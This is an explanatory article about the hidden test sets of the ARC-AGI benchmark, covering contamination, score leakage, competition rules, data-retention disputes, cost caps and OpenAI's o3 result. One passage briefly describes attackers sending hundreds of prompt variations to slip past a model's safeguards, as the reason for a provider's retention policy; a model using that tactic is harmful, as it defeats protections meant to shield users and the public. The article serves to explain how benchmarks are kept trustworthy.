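# The private and semi-private test sets of ARC-AGI

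## Why ARC-AGI keeps some of its tasks secret

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a competition on it called the ARC Prize. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the competition and tests commercial AI models. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games, came out in 2026. In every version, anyone can download some of the tasks, while the Foundation withholds the rest and uses them for its official scores.

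### What a task looks like

In an ARC-AGI task, the solver sees a few demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a test input. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a toy example on 2×2 grids, with numbers standing for colours. In the first pair, the input has a 1 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, and the output has a 1 in all four cells. The other two pairs follow the same pattern, but one input has a 4 at the bottom left and the other has a 6 there. The test input has an 8 at the bottom right, so the answer is four 8s.

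Real tasks are larger, but the easy ones are not much more complicated. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task on nine-by-nine grids in which every red cell gains yellow neighbours on its diagonals, and every blue cell gains orange neighbours above, below and to either side. Most people see this at a glance, but a program has to infer from a handful of example pairs that a cell's colour decides the pattern and its position doesn't matter.

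Only an exact answer earns credit, so an attempt with 80 of 81 cells correct fails. The solver has two attempts at each test input and earns partial credit for solving only some of a task's test inputs. Under the scoring rule in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), each task's score is the fraction of its test inputs answered correctly, and the final score is the average over all tasks.

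### The four sets of ARC-AGI-1

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, the first version of the benchmark has 800 public tasks, 400 for training and 400 for evaluation, and two hidden sets of 100 tasks each.

| Set | Tasks | Dates from | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 400 | 2019 | Anyone |
| Public evaluation set | 400 | 2019 | Anyone |
| Semi-private set | 100 | mid-2024 | The Foundation, and outside companies' models during a test |
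| Private set | 100 | 2019 | A few trusted people, and competition code running offline |

The private set predates both the ARC Prize and Knoop's involvement. Scores on it determined the final rankings in the 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 competitions. The semi-private set came later because the organisers wanted to test models that run only on their makers' servers, which the competition's offline rules excluded. Accounts of its origin differ slightly. Favole and colleagues write that the organisers divided 200 hidden tasks in 2024, whereas the Foundation's documents describe 100 hand-selected tasks added to an existing private set of 100.

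A hundred tasks is a small sample, and this limits what any score on a hidden set can show. Suppose a system would solve a fraction p of all the tasks of this kind that anyone might write. On a test of n such tasks its score will miss p by some amount through luck alone, because the particular tasks happen to suit it or not. The standard error measures the typical size of that miss:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

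For a score of 50% on 100 tasks, this is the square root of 0.25/100, or 0.05, which is 5 percentage points. A miss of up to about two standard errors is unremarkable, so the system's real ability could easily lie anywhere from 40% to 60%. The same score on 400 tasks has a standard error of 2.5 points. (The formula treats every task as simply right or wrong and as independent of the others, which is close enough here.)

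### The argument for secrecy

The case for hiding tasks starts with Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks such as board games. Developers can push a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, and the result reveals little about how the system would cope with a different task. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. *PotARCin* (2026) applies this idea to ARC by treating the demonstration pairs as the experience and the rule that the solver infers from them as the skill. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) draws the same contrast between generalising to novel tasks and being good at tasks for which one can prepare.

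A task is novel only if neither the solver nor the people who build it have seen it. For example, a programmer who has seen the red and blue puzzle above can write a short function that puts yellow cells on the diagonals of red ones. The program will then pass even though the programmer did the learning. ARC Prize's 2024 post *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* says that people who know the problems "risk encoding their intelligence into the solution". Developers can do this without meaning to cheat. The Foundation's guide warns them against looking at the evaluation tasks while they work and against repeatedly adjusting a program based on its evaluation score.

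Large language models can also learn the public tasks without anyone deciding that they should. The tasks and their answers are on GitHub, a code-sharing site, along with many programs that solve them, and companies train their models on text and code from GitHub. A model may therefore have been trained on a public task, its answer and a working solution before a tester presents the task as new. This is called contamination, and an outsider cannot tell how much of it there was from a public score alone.

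The scores that count must therefore come from tasks that neither the system nor its makers have seen. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that the Foundation reports record scores only on the semi-private and private sets.

When ARC Prize introduced the semi-private set, it ran several systems on both that set and the public evaluation set.

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
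|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program, using GPT-4o | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, winner of the 2020 competition | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

The 22-point drop in icecuber's score is nearly five times the standard error of the difference between the two scores, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Training data from GitHub cannot be the cause either, because icecuber has no language model. It is a brute-force search over operations that its author wrote by hand. Either the author had tuned it to the public tasks, or those tasks were easier to begin with. The organisers suspected both.

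The drops for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o are less than two standard errors. Contamination could explain them, but so could easier public tasks or chance. Greenblatt's program, which had GPT-4o write and refine many small Python programs for each task, did as well on hidden tasks as on public ones, whereas heavy memorisation should have produced a gap. These figures are therefore better evidence that a public score can mislead than that contamination was large in 2024, but the case for secrecy depends only on the first claim.

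### Three ways to spoil the test

The most obvious danger is that someone obtains the hidden tasks or that a copy ends up in training data. Keeping the tasks secret protects directly against this, but the protection weakens as more people and machines handle them. The private set stays on offline machines. The semi-private set is called semi-private because the Foundation has to send it to outside companies' servers each time it tests one of their models.

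Score leakage can happen without anyone seeing a task. Suppose a contestant's program scores 20% on the private set, then 21% after the contestant adds one operation, such as reflecting a shape in a line. On a set of 100 tasks, one percentage point is about one task, so the contestant has learned that some hidden task probably calls for reflection. One such hint helps little, but competitions produce thousands of scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) puts the number for the private set at roughly 10,000 between 2020 and 2024. Contestants who keep only the changes that raise their score will slowly fit their programs to those 100 tasks. The organisers can slow this down by reporting fewer scores, or stop it by replacing the tasks.

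Close resemblance between the hidden tasks and the public ones is harder to guard against, because it can undermine the test without any leak. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this could happen. A developer asks a model to invent tasks in the style of the public ones, has it solve them, checks the solutions by computer, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. This can produce millions of tasks, enough for the model to have practised on something close to almost any puzzle in that style. If the hidden puzzles share the style, the model can solve them with little of the adaptation that the test is meant to measure, even though it has never seen them. The Foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions, by accident or by design. Because tighter security would not have prevented it, the Foundation proposes making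 hidden tasks that differ in kind from anything public.

It is debatable whether this last case counts as spoiling. Chollet's measure was how efficiently a system gains skill from experience, and a million practice puzzles is a great deal of experience, which suggests that it does. But a model that can solve a new puzzle after that practice has generalised in a sense, and *ARC-AGI-3* credits current reasoning models with some real ability to adapt.

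### Trusting tasks that outsiders cannot inspect

A drawback of secrecy is that only a small group of people can check the hidden tasks. Critics of a public benchmark can open the files, find a wrong answer or an ambiguous rule, and publish the finding. They can't do this with ARC-AGI's hidden sets, so they have to trust the Foundation that the tasks are sound, that they are about as hard as the public ones, and that no company has seen them early.

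The worry about soundness has some basis. While preparing ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues found and corrected small errors in the cells of a handful of demonstration pairs. They report that the errors did not stop people from solving the tasks. The organisers noticed only in 2024, five years after publication, that the public and hidden sets of ARC-AGI-1 differed in difficulty. However, human testing makes it unlikely that many of the hidden tasks have wrong answer keys. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private set and between them solved every task, and at least two members of the public solved each task in the hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2.

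ARC Prize's funding is more awkward. What ARC Prize called "a small, self-funded team" ran the 2024 competition. In November 2025 ARC Prize (2025) announced donations from five AI laboratories towards the development of ARC-AGI-3. AI Engineer's *ARC Prize Foundation*, an entry in a conference organiser's directory, lists contributions that by August 2026 included $1 million from xAI and $2 million from Ndea. The Foundation tests xAI's models, among others. Ndea is Chollet and Knoop's own AI company, and both sit on the Foundation's board.

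Under the ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy*, donors get no access to hidden tasks and no say over what the Foundation tests or when it publishes. Board members and staff must disclose any stake in a laboratory whose models the Foundation tests, including shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs, and must stay out of decisions about that laboratory. The Foundation publishes the code that runs the tests. For the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, it also publishes each model's outputs, costs and task-by-task scores, so that others can rerun a model on the same tasks and compare. The Foundation says it will investigate attempts to target the hidden sets, and it may strike out the results and bar the offender.

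The policy denies sponsors any special influence over the development of the benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's fundraising. In March 2026, its donor page, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, offered "select donors" a place in advisory groups on the criteria for future benchmarks, and said that large contributors might be invited to join the board. Advising on criteria is much less than seeing the answers, which the page does not offer, but it is still a kind of influence.

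In November 2025 the Foundation announced that a panel of four outside academics would audit its testing. The current policy names three of them: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. They review the scoring method, data security and publication rules only at a high level, and according to the policy they do not review every result. Their review and the open code give outsiders fair grounds to trust the procedure, but neither would be likely to catch someone passing a single hidden task to a friend at a laboratory. To prevent that, the Foundation relies on keeping the number of people with access very small.

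## The two hidden sets and the rules for using them

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, runs the annual ARC Prize competition on the private set. The Foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set.

### A competition entry from upload to score

A team entering in 2024 did most of its work beforehand on its own computers. MindsAI, which reached the highest score, pretrained a language model on the public evaluation set and on synthetic tasks, according to Chollet and colleagues. It then uploaded its program to Kaggle as a notebook, a code file that Kaggle can run unattended. Kaggle ran each notebook on a virtual machine with the 100 private tasks and no internet connection. The code had to finish in under 12 hours, or about seven minutes per task, on a single P100, a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia introduced in 2016.

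MindsAI's program trained its model on the demonstration pairs of each hidden task before answering it, a technique called test-time training. Kaggle checked the answers and sent back only a score. Teams had to publish their code to claim a prize. MindsAI scored 55.5% but chose not to publish, so it received no prize, and first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

Entrants have had better hardware since then. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), a competing team's account of its work, gives the limits for the 2025 contest as four Nvidia L4 GPUs and 12 hours for 240 tasks, or three minutes per task. Each entry in that contest ran on both hidden sets.

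ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* said only that the 2026 limits would be announced at launch. A researcher posting on the forum Hacker News as evilmathkid said they were the same four L4s and 12 hours. A forum comment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with ARC Prize's documentation, which reserves a more powerful GPU, the RTX 6000, for entries to the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest.

Contestants' code can safely run on the secret tasks only because the machine is offline. The code has to read every task in full, so with an internet connection, one extra line could copy them all to the contestant's server. Someone outside could also solve the tasks and send back the answers. The offline rule also excludes models such as GPT-4o and Claude, because querying them would send the tasks off the machine.

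Teams may still use models that they can download and run locally. The ARChitects used one with eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Small models are more practical on the available hardware. For the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *GPT OSS on Kaggle* provides a template for running a downloadable model with about 120 billion parameters on the RTX hardware, but warns that the model is too slow to use for every decision.

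### Why the organisers limit computing power

The organisers limit computing power to reward efficient reasoning, not to keep the tasks secret. ARC Prize argued in 2024 that without a limit, anyone with a data centre could solve ARC-AGI by brute force. In a brute-force search, a computer tries every sequence of basic operations, such as rotating the grid or recolouring a shape, until one turns each demonstration input into its output. The winner of the 2020 contest, icecuber, used this method.

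With 100 operations, there are 10,000 sequences of two steps, a million of three and 100 million of four. Each extra step multiplies the work by 100, so a search can find more complicated rules by running on a bigger computer, even if its method is no better. Chollet and colleagues report that the entries to the 2020 contest, which all used some form of brute-force search, together solved 49% of the private set.

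A language model can guide the search by proposing programs that look promising. Greenblatt's system tried thousands of programs per task to score 43% on the semi-private set. Chollet and colleagues estimate that a similar system could reach 85%, the target for the competition's grand prize, with about 100 million programs per task. For 100 tasks, that would be ten billion programs and would cost several million dollars.

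This is a long extrapolation, because going from thousands of programs to 100 million takes four or five tenfold increases, and each would have to add roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each tenfold increase adds a similar amount. But the gains eventually level off, possibly well before 85%. Trelis estimates that the four L4s on Kaggle cannot produce even the hundreds or thousands of programs per task at which other methods become worthwhile, at least with a model of four billion parameters.

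The case for a limit does not depend on the exact estimate. If a system's score keeps rising as its owner spends more, the score means little unless the budget is also known. Kaggle gives every entry the same budget for the test, which makes scores easier to compare. But teams can spend different amounts on training beforehand, so a rich team can still enter a better-prepared model.

### Sending tasks to outside companies

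In 2024 the organisers opened a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, which had no prizes and was for systems that needed the internet. Entrants could spend up to $10,000 per entry on API fees, whereas Chollet and colleagues estimated that a Kaggle entry had about $10 worth of computing. ARC Prize offered to refund up to $2,500 of the cost of verifying a new record. Entrants had to pay the rest, to encourage them to write economical code.

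To test a commercial model, the Foundation sends each task through an API to the company's servers, which return an answer grid. Encryption protects the task from eavesdroppers in transit, but the company's servers must decrypt it to run the model and could keep a copy.

In November 2025 the Foundation launched ARC Prize Verified, a programme that certifies scores from its own tests on hidden tasks. Companies and researchers had been publishing their own scores, which ARC Prize said were hard to compare because the tasks and prompts differed. Under the current policy, ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to agree to zero data retention. It also switches off web search, since a model could include a puzzle in a search query.

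The Foundation decides which models to test, and it normally requires a commercial API to earn more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with many paying customers has to make its models good at many things, which discourages it from tuning them to one benchmark. This safeguard is only partial, because a large company also gains publicity from a record score and may be able to add puzzles to a model's training without making the model worse at anything else.

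Each score comes from a single run, but the Foundation often tests a model at several reasoning levels, which are settings for how much work the model does before answering. The Foundation can therefore send out the same tasks several times for one model release. The tasks may go to an outside company even when the model is downloadable, because the Foundation uses another provider's API if the model's maker doesn't offer one. Running the model on the Foundation's own machines would expose the tasks less, but it would require a lot of hardware.

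The Foundation has no obvious way to check from outside that a company has kept its promise of zero data retention. ARC Prize acknowledges that tasks may leak over time. Besides the agreements, it relies on releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

### What a larger budget bought

When the 2024 competition ended, the best scores on the two leaderboards were almost the same. MindsAI scored 55.5% on the private set, and Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% on the semi-private set with up to 1,000 times the computing budget. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 small programs per task. Software tested each program on the demonstration pairs, and Claude then wrote variations on the best ones. Without this method, the same model scored 14%.

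The near-tie surprised Chollet and colleagues, who suggested that better algorithms matter a lot and that beating the benchmark may not take massive computing power. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence. With 100 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference between the scores is about 7 points, so one system could actually be 10 points better than the other. The two systems also used different models and methods, on different tasks. Running the same method with both budgets would be a fairer test. The $10,000 figure was also Berman's spending limit, so the winning run may have cost less.

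The tie ended that December, when OpenAI's o3 overtook both scores, and by the end of 2025 commercial systems were well ahead on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report that the best Kaggle entry scored 24% at $0.20 per task, while a program by the company Poetiq, which made repeated calls to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at $31 per task. The 30-point lead came at about 155 times the cost, and it is far too large to be due to chance on sets of 120 tasks.

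The restrictions had held offline entries back, but the entries then caught up quickly. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. The highest score for a commercial model in ARC Prize's *Results* is 95.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, and the difference could be due to chance. Commercial models had passed Chen's score by July, when GPT-5.6 reached 92.5%, so the offline contest was about five months behind.

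### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

In June 2026 the requirement for zero data retention stopped the Foundation from testing Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models on the market. Anthropic had released the model on the condition that Anthropic could store all prompts and outputs for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. Anthropic cannot detect this pattern if it deletes each prompt as soon as the model answers. At first, customers with zero data retention could keep it only for older models.

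The Foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It said it would publish results if it could get them without handing over its hidden tasks.

It is hard to say how much risk the tasks would have faced. Anthropic says that its staff cannot read stored conversations by default, that a small group of approved reviewers can see flagged ones, and that it logs all access. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. A puzzle about coloured grids is unlikely to be flagged. The Foundation has to trust the company under either arrangement, but a stored copy can be stolen or misused later, and an exception for Anthropic would have made it harder to hold other providers to the rule.

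Anthropic's business customers objected too, particularly in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company changed its policy in September after discussions with more than 100 of these customers. It announced a system that would keep the monitoring data in cloud storage under the customer's control. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

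The Foundation's results now include all three Fable models, with ARC-AGI-2 scores of 89.2% for Fable 5, 90.0% for Fable 5.1 and 93.8% for Fable 5.2. The new terms removed the obstacle to testing the later two, provided that the Foundation counted as an eligible customer. It is less clear how ARC Prize came to test Fable 5. The table lists the model under its release date, 9 June, without the test date or the terms, and ARC Prize does not appear to have explained the test publicly.

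### The $10,000 cap

The Foundation's practice is less consistent with its rule on costs, which limits each run on a semi-private set to $10,000. ARC-AGI-3 makes this limit hard to keep because a model plays each game over many turns, and the Foundation pays for the model's work on every turn. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an ARC Prize thread on the social network X, the organisers said that Claude Opus 4.8 had exceeded the limit on the 55 semi-private games. They promised a hard maximum for each game from then on.

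Three months later, the runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost far more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. These are the scores at medium reasoning effort and above, with costs to the nearest $100:

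| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,100 | 98.6% for $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,300 | 98.4% for $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,700 | 99.9% for $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,100 | 98.4% for $19,300 |

All eight runs exceeded the $10,000 cap. If the set still had 55 games, the cap would allow an average of about $180 per game, but the cheapest run averaged $315 and the most expensive $874. ARC Prize explains that higher effort generally cost less because Astra finished the games in fewer actions. That accounts for the differences between the runs, but the Foundation does not appear to have explained why they all exceeded the cap. The policy page refers readers to the Astra results, so someone edited it after those runs and left the cap in place.

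The inconsistency affects how fairly the leaderboard treats older models. In June, ARC Prize changed its instructions to models playing ARC-AGI-3 because the old wording had led some of them to reply with an action and no visible reasoning. It decided not to retest six earlier models, citing an estimated cost of $40,000. Two of the Astra runs each cost more than that. However, spending more money alone probably would not have raised the older models' scores much. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% for about $10,000, and in one game it spent about 490 actions on a single level, cycling through five contradictory theories of how the game worked.

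## OpenAI's o3 result and what a semi-private score shows

The Foundation cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, but it can look for signs of memorised answers by comparing the model's scores on public and hidden tasks. ARC Prize therefore published both scores for systems on its ARC-AGI-Pub leaderboard in 2024. Chollet and colleagues considered a result overfit if the two scores differed by more than 10 percentage points. This check became important that December, when OpenAI's o3 scored far higher on the semi-private set than any earlier system.

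### The 10-point rule

Three results from 2024 show what the comparison can reveal. The last column gives the standard error of the drop, which is how much the drop would typically vary by chance.

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber | 39% | 17% | 22 | 4.5 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 | 5.5 |
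| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 | 5.5 |

Icecuber's program, which has no language model to contaminate, scored 17% on the semi-private set, close to the 20% it scored on the private set in 2020. Its higher public score could be due to tuning or to easier public tasks, since ARC Prize created the public evaluation set first and had not calibrated the sets for difficulty.

Greenblatt's GPT-4o method showed no drop, which is reassuring but not conclusive. With a standard error of 5.5 points, chance could have hidden a real drop of up to about 10 points.

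Ekin Akyürek's team at MIT used test-time training, as MindsAI did. Its system scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. This 15.3-point drop broke the 10-point rule and was 2.8 times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. Chollet and colleagues still listed the result second on the final 2024 leaderboard and do not appear to have explained the exception. A good argument for keeping the result is that tuning the system to the public tasks would have inflated the 62.8%, but the 47.5% would still measure how well the system handled unfamiliar tasks.

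The rule is also crude. A system equally good at both sets, with a success rate of about 50%, would break it by chance about 7% of the time. GPT-4o scored only 9% on the public set, so it could have memorised every answer it got right there, scored zero on the hidden tasks and still passed.

Large drops are not unusual either. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) found that only 11 of 82 papers reported both scores. On ARC-AGI-1, the average drop was 10.8 points, just over the limit, and the median was 6.1. The changes ranged from a 5-point rise to a 37.8-point fall.

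### The December 2024 test

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize tested an early version, now known as o3-preview, and presented the results with OpenAI on a livestream on 20 December 2024.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes tests of o3 at two settings chosen by OpenAI, one with six attempts (called samples) at each task and the other with 1,024. Chollet speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, with another model rating how promising they were.

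| Set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| 400 public tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| 100 semi-private tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| 400 public tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

On the semi-private set, o3 used about 56,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per sample at both settings. At the higher setting it therefore made more attempts, not longer ones. According to ARC Prize, the higher setting used roughly 172 times as much computing. The extra computing added 11.8 points to the semi-private score, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. ARC Prize does not explain why the token count rose only 86-fold on the public set.

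Even the lower score was far above earlier results. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 18% with one attempt per task, and Berman's system held the semi-private record at 53.6%. Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough".

The cost is harder to determine because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. According to *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025), ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 per task for the 1,024-sample setting. In March 2025 it switched to the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and the estimate rose to about $30,000. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives $4,560 per task. At that price, the six-sample run on the semi-private set cost $2,680 in total, or about $27 per task, compared with the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

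These revisions matter because ARC-AGI-Pub had a $10,000 spending limit. ARC Prize ranked the 75.7% score first on the leaderboard and excluded the 87.5% score because that run cost too much. But at the March 2025 estimate, even the six-sample run that scored 75.7% would have cost about $17,000. Whether it met the limit depended on a price nobody knew at the time of the test.

### Did o3 overfit the public tasks?

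Both pairs of scores pass the 10-point rule, but the size of the drop should be judged against luck. For the six-sample runs, the standard errors are:

semi-private: √(0.757 × 0.243 / 100) = 0.043, or 4.3 points

public: √(0.828 × 0.172 / 400) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

Squaring these two numbers, adding them and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference, about 4.7 points. The drop from 82.8% to 75.7% is 7.1 points, or 1.5 standard errors. A gap that large occurs by chance fairly often, so it does not establish overfitting. The 4-point drop in the 1,024-sample runs is even weaker evidence because it is only 1.1 standard errors.

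The figures also don't rule out overfitting. A true drop of 16 points would still be within two standard errors of the observed 7.1-point drop. If the hidden tasks were harder, as icecuber's scores suggest they may have been, even a system with no overfitting would do worse on them.

### Why 87.5% did not win the Grand Prize

OpenAI did not win the competition's $600,000 Grand Prize with o3's score of 87.5%. The prize was for the first team to reach 85% on the private set with code that ran offline on Kaggle, which the team then had to publish. o3 ran on OpenAI's own servers, and OpenAI did not publish it. The 2024 contest had also already closed in November.

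The model could not have run within Kaggle's limits anyway. At the higher setting, it generated 57 million tokens and took nearly 14 minutes per task on OpenAI's hardware, about twice the time Kaggle allowed on its single GPU. ARC Prize said it would keep the Grand Prize open until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution.

It is also uncertain whether o3 would have reached 85% on the private set. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that ARC Prize intended the semi-private and private sets to be similar in difficulty, but nobody ran o3 on the private one. o3's 87.5% score has a standard error of 3.3 points, so a true success rate slightly below 85% would not be surprising.

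*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) argues that o3's result is not comparable with earlier scores because those systems had far less computing power. This objection is strong when o3's 87.5% is compared with MindsAI's 55.5%, which cost about $10 to produce. It is weaker for o3's 75.7%, achieved under the same nominal spending limit as Berman's 53.6%. ARC Prize pointed out that the benchmark was close to saturated even without o3, since a large combination of cheap Kaggle programs could score 81% on the private set.

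### The dispute over training

ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" because OpenAI had said that it trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of its 400 tasks. These easy introductory tasks are separate from the 400 public evaluation tasks on which o3 scored 82.8%. In April 2025, however, ARC Prize wrote that the training included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If that were literally true, o3 would have trained on many evaluation tasks, and its public score would be useless for comparison. The April wording is probably imprecise, since ARC Prize's December wording was more specific.

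In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, accepted that the test had followed the rules but objected to how OpenAI had presented the result. He argued that viewers of the livestream could have thought o3 took the test without preparation, as a person would, when it had been trained on hundreds of examples. He also complained that the published graphs left out the MIT team's work, which made o3's lead look larger.

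*arc agi is a genuine agi test but o3 cheated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument. It distinguishes between testing a system that has been trained on ARC tasks and testing a general model that has not. On this view, o3 and the Kaggle entries took the first test, while most other language models took the second, which is harder. The post's author later withdrew the accusation of cheating but still thought the comparison with other models unfair.

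Commenters replied that a public training set exists for training. One pointed out that nobody had objected when an earlier champion trained on ARC tasks during the test. Another said that if o3's score needed a caveat, so would almost every advance in machine learning, since new systems usually differ from old ones in their training data. OpenAI staff said the ARC tasks were a tiny part of o3's training data and denied fine-tuning the model separately for the benchmark. The post's author was not satisfied, because OpenAI could still have rewarded o3 during its general training for solving ARC tasks.

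Both sides have a point, but about different comparisons. The Kaggle teams prepared for ARC at least as deliberately as OpenAI did, and MindsAI trained on the public evaluation set, so the training gave o3 no obvious unfair advantage over them. The comparison with o1-preview is much harder to interpret, because the two models differed in their training and o3 also made at least six attempts per task, while o1-preview made one. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the 58-point difference came from the training, the extra attempts, or a better model.

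Testing o3 with and without the ARC tasks in its training would have shown how much those tasks helped. Marcus says that Chollet publicly agreed this would have been best. When ARC Prize published the result, it had "not yet tested" a version trained without the tasks. It was still revising the post's prices a year later, but that statement remains, and no one appears to have published such a test since.

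### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 model that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences OpenAI had confirmed: the released model could process images, had less computing power available for each answer, and had further training for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, although ARC Prize thought it had probably been exposed to some of the public tasks indirectly.

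The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to 60%, still well below o3-preview's 75.7%.

At high effort, the model returned answers for 37 of the 100 tasks before ARC Prize gave up. It got 82% of those right, or about 30 tasks. This doesn't show that it matched the December result, because the tasks that came back first tended to be easier. Depending on the 63 missing answers, the full score could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, so ARC Prize kept it off the leaderboard.

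In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, Marcus describes this as a failure to replicate the December result and quotes Knoop as saying that the incomplete run had used up a budget of more than $50,000. The later test was not strictly a replication because it used a different model, and its lower score does not show that the December score was wrong. But Marcus was right that customers could not buy the performance they had seen in December, and outsiders had no way to rerun the original test.

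Marcus also suggested that the MIT team, with 61%, might have done better than the released o3 if the measures were the same. They were not, because the MIT team's scores above 60% were on the public set. On the semi-private set, the team scored 47.5% and o3 scored 53%, a difference that could easily be luck.

The released o3 can't stand in for the missing version without ARC training, because OpenAI had changed the model, its computing power and its later training at the same time. The 23-point fall is too large to be luck, but any of these changes could account for much of it, so it can't simply be attributed to the ARC training.

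### What the semi-private score can settle

The December test showed that o3-preview was not just repeating memorised answers to public tasks. The semi-private tasks were not on GitHub, and each has its own rule. Unless the tasks had leaked, o3-preview must have inferred most of those rules from the demonstration pairs.

Comparing the public and semi-private scores cannot reveal such a leak. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the hidden tasks, the semi-private score would have risen and the gap would have shrunk, making the result look more trustworthy. OpenAI could have kept the tasks when ARC Prize sent the same 100 to its servers to test GPT-4o and o1-preview, but there is no public evidence that it did. The released o3 also scored much lower on those tasks, which is slight evidence against a leak, because a company that had the answers would probably have used them again.

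A high score on a hidden test set could also come from long practice on similar puzzles rather than general reasoning, because such practice would raise the public and semi-private scores together. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much such practice has helped recent models. Vahdati and colleagues report that by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $1.88 per task. A score like o3-preview's therefore no longer required an enormous budget, but the newer models may also have had more practice, which makes their scores difficult to interpret too.

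Chollet did not think o3's score made it an artificial general intelligence, because the model still failed some very easy tasks. Even with 1,024 samples, it missed about 34 of the 400 public tasks. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) describes one of them, in which the solver has to draw lines between blue squares and color blue any rectangle that a line crosses. Outsiders can study this failure because the task is public, but for the semi-private tasks that o3 missed, they have only the score.

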